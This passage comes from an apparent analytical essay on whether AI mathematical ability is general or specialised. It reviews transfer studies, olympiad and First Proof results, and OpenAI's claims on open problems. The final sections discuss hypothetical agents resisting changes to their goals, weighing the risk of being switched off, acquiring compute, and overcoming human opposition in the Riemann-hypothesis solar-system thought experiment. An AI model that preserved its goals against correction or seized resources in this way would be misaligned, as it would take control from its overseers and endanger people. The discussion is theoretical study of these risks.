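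The training material is also not knowledge of the physical world in the ordinary sense. One test theorem states that the normal ordering of a certain product of quantum field operators is zero. Normal ordering is a rule for rearranging the operators, and the proof follows from its definition and some lemmas supplied in the prompt. The untrained prover cited two lemmas that don't exist, while PhysProver used the supplied ones. Zhang and colleagues credit much of the improvement to this better use of context, which would help with any unfamiliar library, whether or not its subject is physics.

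Fine-tuning on proofs written by people or by other provers also lowered the physics score, from 34.0% to 27.6%, but fine-tuning on the prover's own correct proofs raised it to 35.6%. In *ROSS*, fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers to mathematics problems improved its coding and instruction following by more than the method the paper proposed did. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), which trained models to refute false statements, also found that gains on other mathematics tests came from the reinforcement learning stage, not the imitation stage before it. A plausible explanation is that training on text in someone else's style disturbs what a model already knows more than training on its own correct answers does. If so, the losses in Huan and colleagues' study are weak evidence about whether mathematics and conversation draw on the same knowledge.

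### Changing the mixture in pretraining

All the models discussed so far had been trained on a lot of mathematics before the experiments began. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, partly avoided this problem by pretraining models from scratch. Their corpus has about 10 trillion tokens in seven categories, including web text, books, code and mathematics. They removed one category at a time and increased the others proportionally to keep the total number of training tokens fixed.

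A 5-billion-parameter model trained without the mathematics category still solved 44% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 65% for a model trained on all categories. On MATH500, a set of harder competition problems, it solved 12% compared with 38%. General text, which contains some mathematics, seems to teach a fair amount of everyday arithmetic, but more of it was a poor substitute for the specialised material.

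The main model trained with code scored 14.4% lower on mathematics, in relative terms, than the one trained without it, although many researchers had believed that code improves reasoning in general. Zhao and colleagues counted only programs with the comments removed as code, and trained both models on mixtures of code and explanation. They suggest that earlier studies credited code with the effect of such mixtures.

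Because the training budget is fixed, a model trained without code is trained on more of other data, including mathematics. The loss therefore reflects what the model could have trained on instead of code. This is a narrower measurement than whether code harms mathematics.

The paper's appendix repeats the comparison with four other models, and some of the results reverse. Removing code from the training mixture raised the average of the listed mathematics scores in all four, by about one to two points. But on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, including code lowered the main model's score by 47% and raised the scores of all four other models. The benefit of mathematics for programming also varies. Including mathematics raised the main model's score on CodeForces problems by 37%, while one of the other four models improved, one got worse and two stayed the same. The effect on common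 sense was small but more consistent. Including mathematics lowered all four models' scores by 0.7 to 1.6 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the kind of mathematics but kept the amount fixed. They trained a simple classifier to tell code from ordinary prose and used it to select mathematical texts laid out like code, with explicit subgoals, indented steps and checks at the end. Replacing part of the mathematics with these texts raised the average mathematics score by 17.6% in relative terms, with a 23% gain on MATH and a 6% drop on GSM8K. The classifier was not trained on mathematics, so it selected texts by layout rather than mathematical content. The selected texts are also about five times as long as the problems in the MATH collection used for comparison, so length alone could explain part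 of the effect.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, separated facts from habits more cleanly by building a small artificial world with 64 entities and 8 relations. Each fact links one entity to another through a relation, as in "Ann's teacher is Bob". They trained a small network on every fact individually and on worked chains that combined several facts, but left a fraction $q$ of the facts out of all the chains. They then tested the network on chains that used at least one of those omitted facts.

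A network that has only seen single facts has never practised linking them, and one that has only seen chains has never met the missing facts. Mixtures of the two did better than either alone. The network could therefore apply a skill it had practised on some facts to others it knew only singly. For a simplified version of the network, with many entities and chains of length $L$, Huang and colleagues derived the best weight to put on single facts:

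$$\beta=\frac{1}{2-z+\sqrt{z^2-z+1}},\qquad z=L(1-q)$$

When half the facts are missing from the chains, this gives 0.50 for two-step chains and 0.58 for four-step chains, so longer chains need more time on plain facts.

They also pretrained a 150-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of mathematics, varying the share of worked solutions. Prediction error on GSM8K solutions was 1.785 with only general mathematical web text, 1.608 with 20% worked solutions, and 7.513 with only worked solutions. The worked solutions totalled only 277 million tokens, so the model trained on them alone went through them about 36 times and largely memorised them. Both sources were mathematical, so this part of the study concerns the mix of training data within one field.

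### Base models that have already read the mathematics

The experiments with games and puzzles support the idea of a general planner, since the same habits help with very different kinds of goals. But they can't show that the planner uses a single world model. Suppose again that an agent has two unconnected networks, one for the physical world and one for proofs, and add a shared routine that checks the output of both. Training that routine on poker would improve the proofs, even though the networks would still have no facts in common.

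A lack of transfer is equally weak evidence that two tasks share nothing. If training on mathematics doesn't help with chemistry, the two may have nothing in common, or pretraining may already have taught the model everything they share. Enough further training can erase a benefit, as happened with AlphaGeometry 2's head start in mathematics. Forgetting, or a test that depends on the format of the answer, can also hide a real benefit.

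Pretraining may also explain why some fields benefit from almost any training and others don't. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on one field transferred much less to logic and puzzles than to mathematics and science. On the logic test, a model trained on logic reached about 97%, while models trained on mathematics or science levelled off at roughly 30%. The paper suggests that pretraining includes too few logic problems and puzzles. If so, mathematics improves easily because the model has already read so much of it, and further training mainly teaches the model to use what it has learned. Fields that benefit from each other can also interfere. In one case, training on mathematics after science lowered the science score by 12.9 points.

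The models that Zhao and colleagues pretrained without the mathematics category would make a better starting point for a test. Researchers could train one of them on Kuhn poker and give the same training to an otherwise identical model whose pretraining included mathematics. If both improved at mathematics by a similar amount, the habits learned from the game would be useful even to a model with little mathematical knowledge. If only the second model improved, the game would have been drawing out knowledge from mathematical text. Neither result would show that facts about the physical world help with proofs. To test that, researchers would have to vary the amount of pretraining text about the physical world while holding mathematics, code and reasoning practice fixed, and none of these studies does so.

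## General-purpose language models on olympiad and open problems since 2025

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind scored 28 points out of 42 with two specialised systems that worked in formal languages and took up to three days on a problem. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 with a language model that read the problems and wrote its proofs in English. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

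These models look more like a planner with a replaceable goal than AlphaProof does, because a user changes the goal by typing a different problem. They have also learned from text about almost every subject. But as with the general models that write Lean proofs, much of their skill may come from mathematical training. Their training text probably includes most published mathematics, and a company can also reward them for solving problems during reinforcement learning.

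### Two gold-medal scores in 2025

Luong and Lockhart used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Google's model explores several possible solutions in parallel before answering. It solved five of the six problems perfectly within the contestants' time limit. The olympiad's coordinators graded the answers by the criteria they applied to students and confirmed that the solutions were complete and correct, but they did not examine the model or how Google had used it.

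OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier for an experimental model, based on its own test rather than an official olympiad result. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying that the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. According to The Decoder, three former olympiad winners graded its proofs.

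Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, as Willison noted. That problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 board so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2,112, compared with 4,048 for the obvious arrangement, which leaves the diagonal uncovered. Solving the problem requires finding an unusual arrangement of the gaps and proving that no smaller number works. OpenAI's model reported that it had no solution instead of inventing one, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview on an investor's website.

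Luong and Lockhart say that they gave this version of Gemini additional reinforcement learning, with techniques that could use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem proving. They also gave it access to a curated corpus of good solutions to mathematics problems, but they don't say how large the corpus was or whether the model trained on it or consulted it while working. The model's instructions included general hints about olympiad problems. Luong and Lockhart thank 50 people for providing data and evaluations.

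Wei wrote that OpenAI had reached this level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology", and The Decoder reports the company's claim that it had not trained the model specifically on olympiad tasks. Wei told Scientific American that the team wanted to attack hard problems with general-purpose methods, hoping they would also work outside mathematics. The core team was three people who worked for two months, building on work by the rest of the company.

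OpenAI's statements could all be true of a model with a great deal of mathematical training. A general method can produce specialised knowledge from specialised data. AlphaZero's method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each of its three games, and none could play the others. The statement about olympiad tasks also leaves room for training on other competitions, textbook exercises or university problems. OpenAI's statements concern the method and the target, but the question for the orthogonality argument is what the model learned from.

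The achievement rules out one explanation of AlphaProof's success, that machines need an exact verifier to produce long correct proofs, because neither model could run Lean during the test. Training must still have included some way to distinguish good proofs from bad ones, which neither company has explained in detail. If it was a grader that works only on mathematics, the models also had a form of specialised training.

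### Unpublished problems and independent referees

Olympiad problems are new each year, but they use a limited set of techniques that thousands of training books cover. Research problems are a harder test if their answers are not already online. First Proof, a project run by a group of mathematicians, uses problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published.

For the informal first batch, in February 2026, the organisers released ten problems and let anyone work on them for a week. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents an internal model's attempts at all ten. OpenAI thought at least five were probably correct. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that experts judged another attempt, which OpenAI had been confident about, to be wrong. OpenAI's researchers had sometimes prompted the model as it worked, and nobody outside the company could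 check how much this helped.

For the second batch, the organisers ran the tests themselves (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system could call only publicly available models. It had to take all ten problems at once and return its solutions within 24 hours, with no further human input. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Three university teams entered harnesses, programs that call a language model many times, for example to write a solution and then to criticise it. Thirty specialists refereed the anonymous solutions much as they would for a journal, and each solution received at least two reports.

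Before choosing the ten problems, the organisers gave the candidates to several slightly weaker models for up to 30 minutes each, and no model solved any of the ten. The organisers dropped one candidate because a model reduced it at once to a published result, and another because a model found a reference from which the answer followed quickly. This screening makes the batch harder than a random sample of research questions, but every problem had a human proof of at most eight pages, which makes the batch easier than much of what mathematicians work on.

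In *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, Castelvecchi (2026) reports that for each of seven problems, at least one system produced a solution that was correct or needed only minor corrections. The best system, ProofCouncil, solved six. It was built by a team centred on ETH Zurich and used models from all three leading American companies to check or improve ChatGPT's answers. Castelvecchi adds that the team had tuned it beforehand on 30 problems that mathematicians sent in.

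The second problem is the clearest case of what the models got from the literature. A Möbius band is a strip of paper given a half twist and joined at its ends. The geometer Richard Schwartz had proved that a strip one unit wide must be longer than $\sqrt3$ units to form one. The proof took him about four years of intermittent work and settled a question that had been open for almost 50 years. For First Proof he asked for the corresponding result about maps that stretch and squeeze triangles, so that a system could not simply cite his theorem. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to solve the problem fairly quickly, and thought that someone who didn't know it might need years.

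Three systems solved the problem, all by adapting Schwartz's published proof, which supplied the idea that had been missing for half a century. Several solutions reused his terminology and his labels for points without citing him. Adapting the proof takes skill, because the model has to recognise that it is relevant and rework it for a different kind of map.

By contrast, one AI system solved the fifth problem. The problem concerns a heat equation with random noise and an extra push wherever the solution equals zero, and asks whether the equation can have more than one long-run statistical pattern. Three specialists had needed four to five weeks to solve it, partly because none of them had all the necessary expertise. The AI system proved that there is at most one pattern, by a different route that impressed the referees.

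No system made substantial progress on the fourth problem, in metric geometry, though Larry Guth estimated that it took him only about two weeks at a third of his working time. The time a problem takes a person therefore seems to be a poor guide to how hard it is for these models. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, either in subject or in proof ideas. Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team said that in some cases the systems lacked one more unexpected idea, which the human proof used to close the last gap.

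Abouzaid and colleagues also found that the solutions often worked through routine steps in careful detail but did not properly justify the hardest one, sometimes attributing it to "standard arguments". Lean would have rejected such a step. A text predictor might well acquire this habit from published papers, where authors do the same, usually with better reason.

Four months later the models had improved. First Proof (2026) reports the third batch, whose testing took place from 2 to 5 October on problems with proofs of up to 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's public models, solved seven of the ten with a single prompt for each, at a total cost of $36. ProofCouncil, which now used Astra together with models from Anthropic and Google, solved nine at a cost of $1,888. Some system solved every problem. (The organisers count ProofCouncil's score as two better than before, which implies seven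 in the second batch, not the six in Castelvecchi's report.)

The $36 result is the best evidence so far that a general product can do research mathematics. People also use Astra for programming, letters and other everyday tasks, and the organisers ran it themselves. Nobody trained it further on the individual problem, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaProof, or wrote a skeleton for each problem, as FunSearch requires.

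The third batch was also the first to include a system built on an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) identifies the system as Humanize, which runs Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It cost about $2,000 to run, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. Referees thought it generally weaker than the best model of December 2025.

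Kimi K3 can do some mathematics, since it proved 81% of the single calculus steps in *ProofGap*. Like Astra, it was presumably pretrained on a large share of the public web, so access to ordinary text doesn't explain the difference between them. The explanation might be scale, better reinforcement learning of every kind, or much more training on mathematics specifically. Only the last would favour the view that the skill is specialised, and OpenAI hasn't published enough to tell which it is.

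### Problems that had been open for years

First Proof's problems have known answers. Success on an unsolved problem means more, but outsiders have less control over the test, because the company decides which problems to try and which results to announce.

In October 2025 the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Finding them was useful, but it tests knowledge of the literature rather than the ability to prove something new.

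The next claim about an Erdős problem has held up much better. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, most points have four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about $2n$ pairs. A grid with spacing $1/5$ gives more. Most points are then one unit from the four points five steps away along their row or column, and from the eight points three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. That makes 12 neighbours and about $6n$ pairs.

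As $n$ grows, better choices of spacing make the multiplier grow too, though extremely slowly. Most specialists believed that nothing could do essentially better. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found an infinite family of arrangements that beats the grids by a polynomial factor. In other words, for some fixed $\delta>0$ the number of pairs is at least about

$$n^{1+\delta}$$

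for arbitrarily large $n$, whereas the count for the grids falls below this for any fixed $\delta$ once $n$ is large enough. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model. OpenAI said it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, designed it to search through proof strategies or aimed it at this problem. This claim is stronger than the one about the olympiad because it covers all of mathematics, but it doesn't rule out mathematics in the training. A model could have practised on a million mathematics problems and a million programming tasks without being trained "specifically" for either.

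The goal has almost nothing to do with the physical world. The result is hard to attribute to recall, because it contradicted the published opinion, which favored the grids. The model may still have assembled the construction from published techniques.

That seems to have happened in at least one later case. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released by OpenAI in the summer of 2026, presented ten new results by an internal version of Astra. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all the solutions would cost about $2,000. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean. Scientific American later reported that the key step in one of the results combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

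The price is weak evidence of how reliable the model is. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, observed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had paid for without getting a solution. The announcement would look the same whether the model had succeeded in ten of twelve attempts or ten of a thousand.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for deciding whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed that it can. In the company's construction, a smooth force acts on a fluid initially at rest, which forms a vortex that spirals inward, stretches and accelerates while its total energy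 stays finite.

This goal has a physical subject, but it is still abstract. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so a breakdown shows where the equations stop describing fluids. No experiment with water could settle whether one occurs, and observation would, if anything, suggest the wrong answer. Intuition about how vortices behave may still help someone think of the construction, and the model's training data surely included a great deal about them. Of all the cases so far, this is the one where knowledge of the physical world had the best chance of helping with a proof. But a language model learns about physical fluids from the same papers as the mathematics of fluids, so we can't tell from the proof which of the two helped.

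The work was not autonomous in First Proof's sense. OpenAI assigned a group of agents to each version of the problem, with some trying to prove that flows stay smooth and others trying to prove the opposite. It also assigned agents to the other open prize problems. The agents were copies of its model that could run code, read a stored version of the internet and message one another. About 100 of them solved an easier question, about fluids with no viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the solution to the easier question. They used another AI system to collect each group's most useful insights, which they passed to the other groups. When a further-trained version of the model became available, they switched to it.

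A group of around 10,000 agents found the proof after about 88 hours, and Astra needed another 17 hours to formalize it in Lean. Work on this problem produced about 130 billion tokens, nearly half as many as in AlphaProof's pretraining corpus. The staff cannot have supplied the mathematics in most of that text, but they provided the decomposition into variants, judged this problem the most promising, and set the intermediate goal. Much of that is planning, which the formula for choosing actions assigns to the agent.

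A dispute about training data followed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that it later traced to their work. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that Buckmaster asked whether the model had been trained on their Codex sessions and got no answer, though he said he was not accusing anyone.

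OpenAI says that its staff and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. The company thinks it improbable that anonymised records of the pair's sessions with its products contributed to its models' training, but it can't be certain. This affects more than credit, because OpenAI can't say exactly how general the model's preparation was without knowing whether a year of expert drafts on nearly the same problem went into it.

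Outsiders have checked the proof only in part. Lean accepted the formal version, but the paper runs to 166 pages, and in September the physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think any person had completely verified it. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two proofs. If so, the theorem probably stands, but Lean has not verified the proof in the paper.

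### Four thousand problems and one procedure

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, unlike the Navier–Stokes work, which used a swarm of agents.

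The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes two exceptions to the standard procedure. One is a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The other is a claim that the Riemann zeta function, which controls how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. The full Riemann hypothesis would lower that limit to 1/2.

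If the account is accurate, this model is the closest example yet of the planner in the formula. With fixed parameters, it pursued thousands of different abstract objectives in fields from number theory to operator algebras, and its users changed little between attempts except the statement of the goal. By contrast, Wagner needed a new network for every conjecture, and AlphaProof retrained itself on each hard theorem. In Millidge's terms, the model has a good deal of orthogonality at runtime, at least within mathematics.

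The success rate is unclear. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but OpenAI published only results it judged significant, some families contain several results, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how hard the 4,000 problems were. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI disclosed neither the model's name nor the prompts, and that the panel of mathematicians it consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) does quote part of a prompt, which instructed the model to resolve the problem in full even if it was open.

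Errors appeared within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results then had a Lean version. For the rest, readers depend on arguments that can be very hard to follow. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said that, as a journal editor, he would have put one of the papers straight in the bin.

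Claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt are even harder to check than the proofs. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT advises treating them as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the result. The argument that one planner serves many goals depends on what found each proof and how many attempts it took, and a valid Lean proof does not show either. The manuscripts are therefore weaker evidence for that argument than the seven problems that Astra solved for First Proof.

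### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI announced further results on 26 October, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use it to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and its predictions match experiments extremely well. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the theory is consistent without approximations, and proving this is half of another million-dollar problem. The agreement with experiment had convinced physicists for decades, but it is not part of the proof.

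Five physicists whom OpenAI had asked to assess the work said on 10 November that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked whether the statement in the Lean code, which is about a million lines long, matched the real problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released. The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished this half of the problem by the 1990s. He thinks a solution to the other half, where no such groundwork exists, is probably still far off.

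Witten's remark suggests that the model contributed endurance to an existing programme. That account fits the second problem of First Proof and the paper that combined two earlier ideas, but it fits the unit distance problem less well, where the experts had expected a different answer.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. By his account, he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced me", he wrote, and supplied key steps that he could not yet explain. AlphaEvolve also needed human experts to choose where to look.

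Reports disagree about how far others have checked this proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, published on 22 November, says specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), published three days later, says nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis. The number theorist James Maynard was nevertheless 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. The same question remained open for a second paper from that day, in which Alpöge and Buckmaster claim that a fluid can break down without any outside force. That proof also depends on a numerical certificate they had not released.

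### One capacity, or a specialist inside a larger model

One reading of these results is that a sufficiently capable general model is a mathematician, among other things. The strongest support comes from First Proof, where a public model solved most of a set of unpublished problems under rules that outsiders enforced. The Navier–Stokes agents also used non-mathematical skills, such as writing code, searching papers and dividing work among thousands of agents. If those skills came from training on other tasks, that training contributed to the proof. On this reading, the reliance on published work is not a problem, because human mathematicians also learn from papers and a world model should include what others have discovered.

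The companies may instead have built a specialised mathematical system inside a larger model. Google DeepMind has said that it added theorem-proving data, curated solutions and hints for its 2025 entry. The models do best on problems close to existing literature. Astra writes Lean well enough to formalise research papers, a skill that people rarely acquire from general reading. Specialised training could leave a network's mathematical knowledge as separate from its knowledge of steel and freight as if the two were in different models, though the user would still see one system.

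The results support the first reading more strongly for the planner than for the world model. A single set of parameters can clearly pursue a great many mathematical goals without retraining, and it seems to use the same search habits on all of them. The results don't show whether a model would prove fewer theorems if it knew less about everything else, because they all came from models that had both kinds of training.

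The companies could settle much of this with data they already have or could obtain. The most informative would be one model's scores after pretraining, after reinforcement learning on tasks other than mathematics, and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. If most of the gain came before the last stage, the ability to solve research problems would be largely general. If almost all of it came in the last stage, that ability would be largely the result of training on mathematics, even in a general-purpose model.

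It would also help to know how much of the training was mathematics, both in the text and in the rewarded tasks, and how the training graded proofs in ordinary language. A grader that had learned to judge all kinds of arguments would have different implications from one that experts had built for olympiad solutions. For the open problems, outsiders would need the full list of attempts, the prompts, and a search of the training data for drafts and near-solutions. That search is hard to omit given OpenAI's own statement about user data.

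Knowing how much mathematics a model was trained on would not show what the rest of its training data contributed. Measuring that would require an experiment that holds the mathematics fixed and varies the other text, which the transfer studies also lack. At this scale, the experiment would be expensive and would produce a worse product, so it is unlikely that any company has run it.

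## Whether a general agent can acquire mathematical skill when its goal requires it

An agent that wants a proof of T but knows little mathematics can study first instead of immediately printing its best guess. Learning is an action with consequences, like buying steel, so a planner can compare it with other actions. The agent could train a network on formal proofs, write a search program, rent more computers or hire a mathematician.

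Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis gives a general reason to expect an agent to acquire mathematical skill when its goal requires it. He argues that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These aims include cognitive enhancement, which means reasoning better and knowing more. He also suggests that advanced software agents might download skills and radically modify their own cognitive architecture.

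Bostrom also argues that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, since a later version with different goals would no longer pursue the current ones. Retraining can have side effects. For example, one model's score on non-reasoning tasks fell by more than half after it was trained to imitate mathematics solutions. A cautious agent might therefore leave its own parameters unchanged and train a separate specialist.

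### The argument in steps

Suppose again that the agent's only goal is to print a proof of T that Lean accepts.

1. The agent estimates the chance $p_0$ that the best string it could print now is a valid proof. For a hard theorem this is close to zero.
2. It knows that certain activities, such as training networks on Lean proofs, produce systems that prove theorems.
3. From the record of those activities, it estimates the chance $p_1$ that such a system would prove T.
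4. It estimates the chance $r$ that the plan fails before the system is ready, perhaps because the money runs out or somebody switches the agent off.
5. It compares the two plans and learns first if
$$(1-r)\,p_1>p_0$$
6. It obtains the chips, writes the training code and fixes whatever goes wrong.
7. The trained system finds a proof, and the agent prints it.

Steps 2, 3, 4 and 6 use ordinary knowledge of the world, including engineering, money and people. The agent can do step 1 by remembering how often its guesses have failed, and step 5 is the planner's usual comparison. Only step 7 requires skill at proving theorems, which the agent lacks until it completes step 6.

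Step 3 matters most because it replaces a logical question with an empirical one. AlphaProof solved 43.7% of past olympiad problems with 12 TPU-hours of search each. Someone who knows that figure but can't prove anything could reasonably set $p_1$ at about 0.4 for a similar problem. If $r$ is 0.1, learning first succeeds with probability 0.36, compared with perhaps one in a million for a guess.

This also restores part of the Oracle argument. An Oracle asked which string passes has to find the proof itself, but if the agent asks what would probably happen if it trained a network for 20 days, experience with earlier networks is enough for a rough answer. Steel and freight now matter to the agent, because the chips and power stations used for training depend on them.

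### The Riemann hypothesis and the solar system

In one thought experiment, people ask an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone. An entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum, suggests the idea may come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Bostrom used a version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

The AI in the story isn't hostile to people, but its score depends only on the answer, so it will give up anything else for a slightly better chance of finding it. Its plan mostly requires physics, engineering and a way to overcome human opposition, and very little number theory. The story is therefore an extreme case of steps 2 to 6.

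Hardware may not be the best thing for such an agent to acquire. When AlphaProof's budget grew 360,000-fold, its combinatorics score rose by only 9 points, so a better training method might help more than a thousand times as many chips. But an agent that values nothing except the answer has no reason to choose between them. It would pursue both until the extra computers stopped improving its chances or the effort of getting them delayed the answer. (If the proof that Alpöge and Claude announced in November 2026 holds up, the problem itself needed nothing close to a solar system.)

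### What a specialist costs per theorem

Millidge's objection that readiness for every goal is expensive has less force against an agent that learns on demand, since it stores the ability to learn and pays for each skill when it needs it. The price can still be high. AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning stage took $F=80{,}000$ TPU-days, and a search of 12 TPU-hours costs $c=0.5$ TPU-days. If the agent attempts $n$ theorems with the same network, each one costs

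$$\frac{F}{n}+c$$

| Theorems attempted | Share of training (TPU-days) | Search (TPU-days) | Total per theorem (TPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 0.5 | 80,000.5 |
| 100 | 800 | 0.5 | 800.5 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 160,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each attempt takes 8.5 TPU-days, so at a success rate of 43.7%, each proof takes about 19. AlphaProof's developers also used 100,000 TPU-days to translate problems into Lean. Spread over 10,000 theorems, that adds 10 TPU-days per attempt, for a total of 18.5.

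Whether training pays depends on the alternative. If an untrained search needs $c_0$ TPU-days per theorem, training is cheaper once

$$n>\frac{F}{c_0-c}$$

With $c_0=1{,}000$, that happens after about 80 theorems. If untrained search would never prove a theorem in practice, training is worthwhile even for one attempt, provided the agent has the resources to train.

The compute an agent needs per theorem depends on the theorem and on whether the network has other uses. An agent with a single theorem to prove uses almost 10,000 times as much per theorem as an agent with 10,000 theorems, but it would use the same 80,000 TPU-days if it wanted the proof only for the prize money.

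Both agents could also use a prover that someone else trained. GPT-6 Astra's attempts at First Proof's third batch cost $3.60 per problem because OpenAI had already paid for the training and could spread that cost over all its customers.

### Giving a general model a library

The easiest way to acquire a skill is often to look things up. Srinivasan and Patawar (2026) tested this in *LAMP* on combinatorics on words, the study of patterns in strings of letters. Mathlib has no section on the subject, so they wrote a small Lean library of 22 definitions and 71 lemmas.

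One of its definitions is that of a border, a shorter string that both begins and ends a word. For example, "abra" is a border of "abracadabra". The word has 11 letters and the border has 4, so the word repeats with period $11-4=7$, meaning that each letter matches the one seven places later, if there is one. LAMP proved the general form of this fact.

LAMP uses one general language model in several roles. A planner chooses a strategy in ordinary language, a builder turns it into Lean, and a verifier runs Lean and returns any errors. The planner can propose up to three plans, and the builder can attempt each one up to three times. The planner and builder both receive the library's source code, and the builder can also search Mathlib, inspect the current proof state and query an index of how the library's concepts relate.

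With Kimi K2.6 as its model, LAMP proved 87 of 90 theorems, while the same model without LAMP's roles and tools proved 53. Three specialised provers that received the same information about the library proved 8, 3 and 1. Kimi therefore learned a new subject from written material far better than the specialised provers did.

LAMP's advantage over the bare model comes partly from its repeated attempts. When Srinivasan and Patawar removed the tools but kept the nine attempts, LAMP still proved 84.4% of the theorems, and without a separate planner it proved 85.6%. Most of the theorems it no longer proved were among the 17 hardest, where it went from 15 proofs to 8 without tools and to 10 without the planner.

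The experiment shows that a general model can use new mathematical knowledge without retraining. It is weaker evidence about whether the model could have gathered that knowledge itself, because people chose the definitions, proved the basic lemmas and wrote the index. They also wrote the test theorems.

### Building the library from scratch

DreamProver (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds its own collection of lemmas, starting with none. It alternates between two phases. In the "wake" phase, a general language model tries to prove a set of practice theorems and breaks the hard ones into smaller claims. In the "sleep" phase, the program groups these claims by meaning and asks the model for more general lemmas that would help prove each group. It keeps the lemmas it can prove in Lean and discards those it rarely uses, which keeps the collection below 100.

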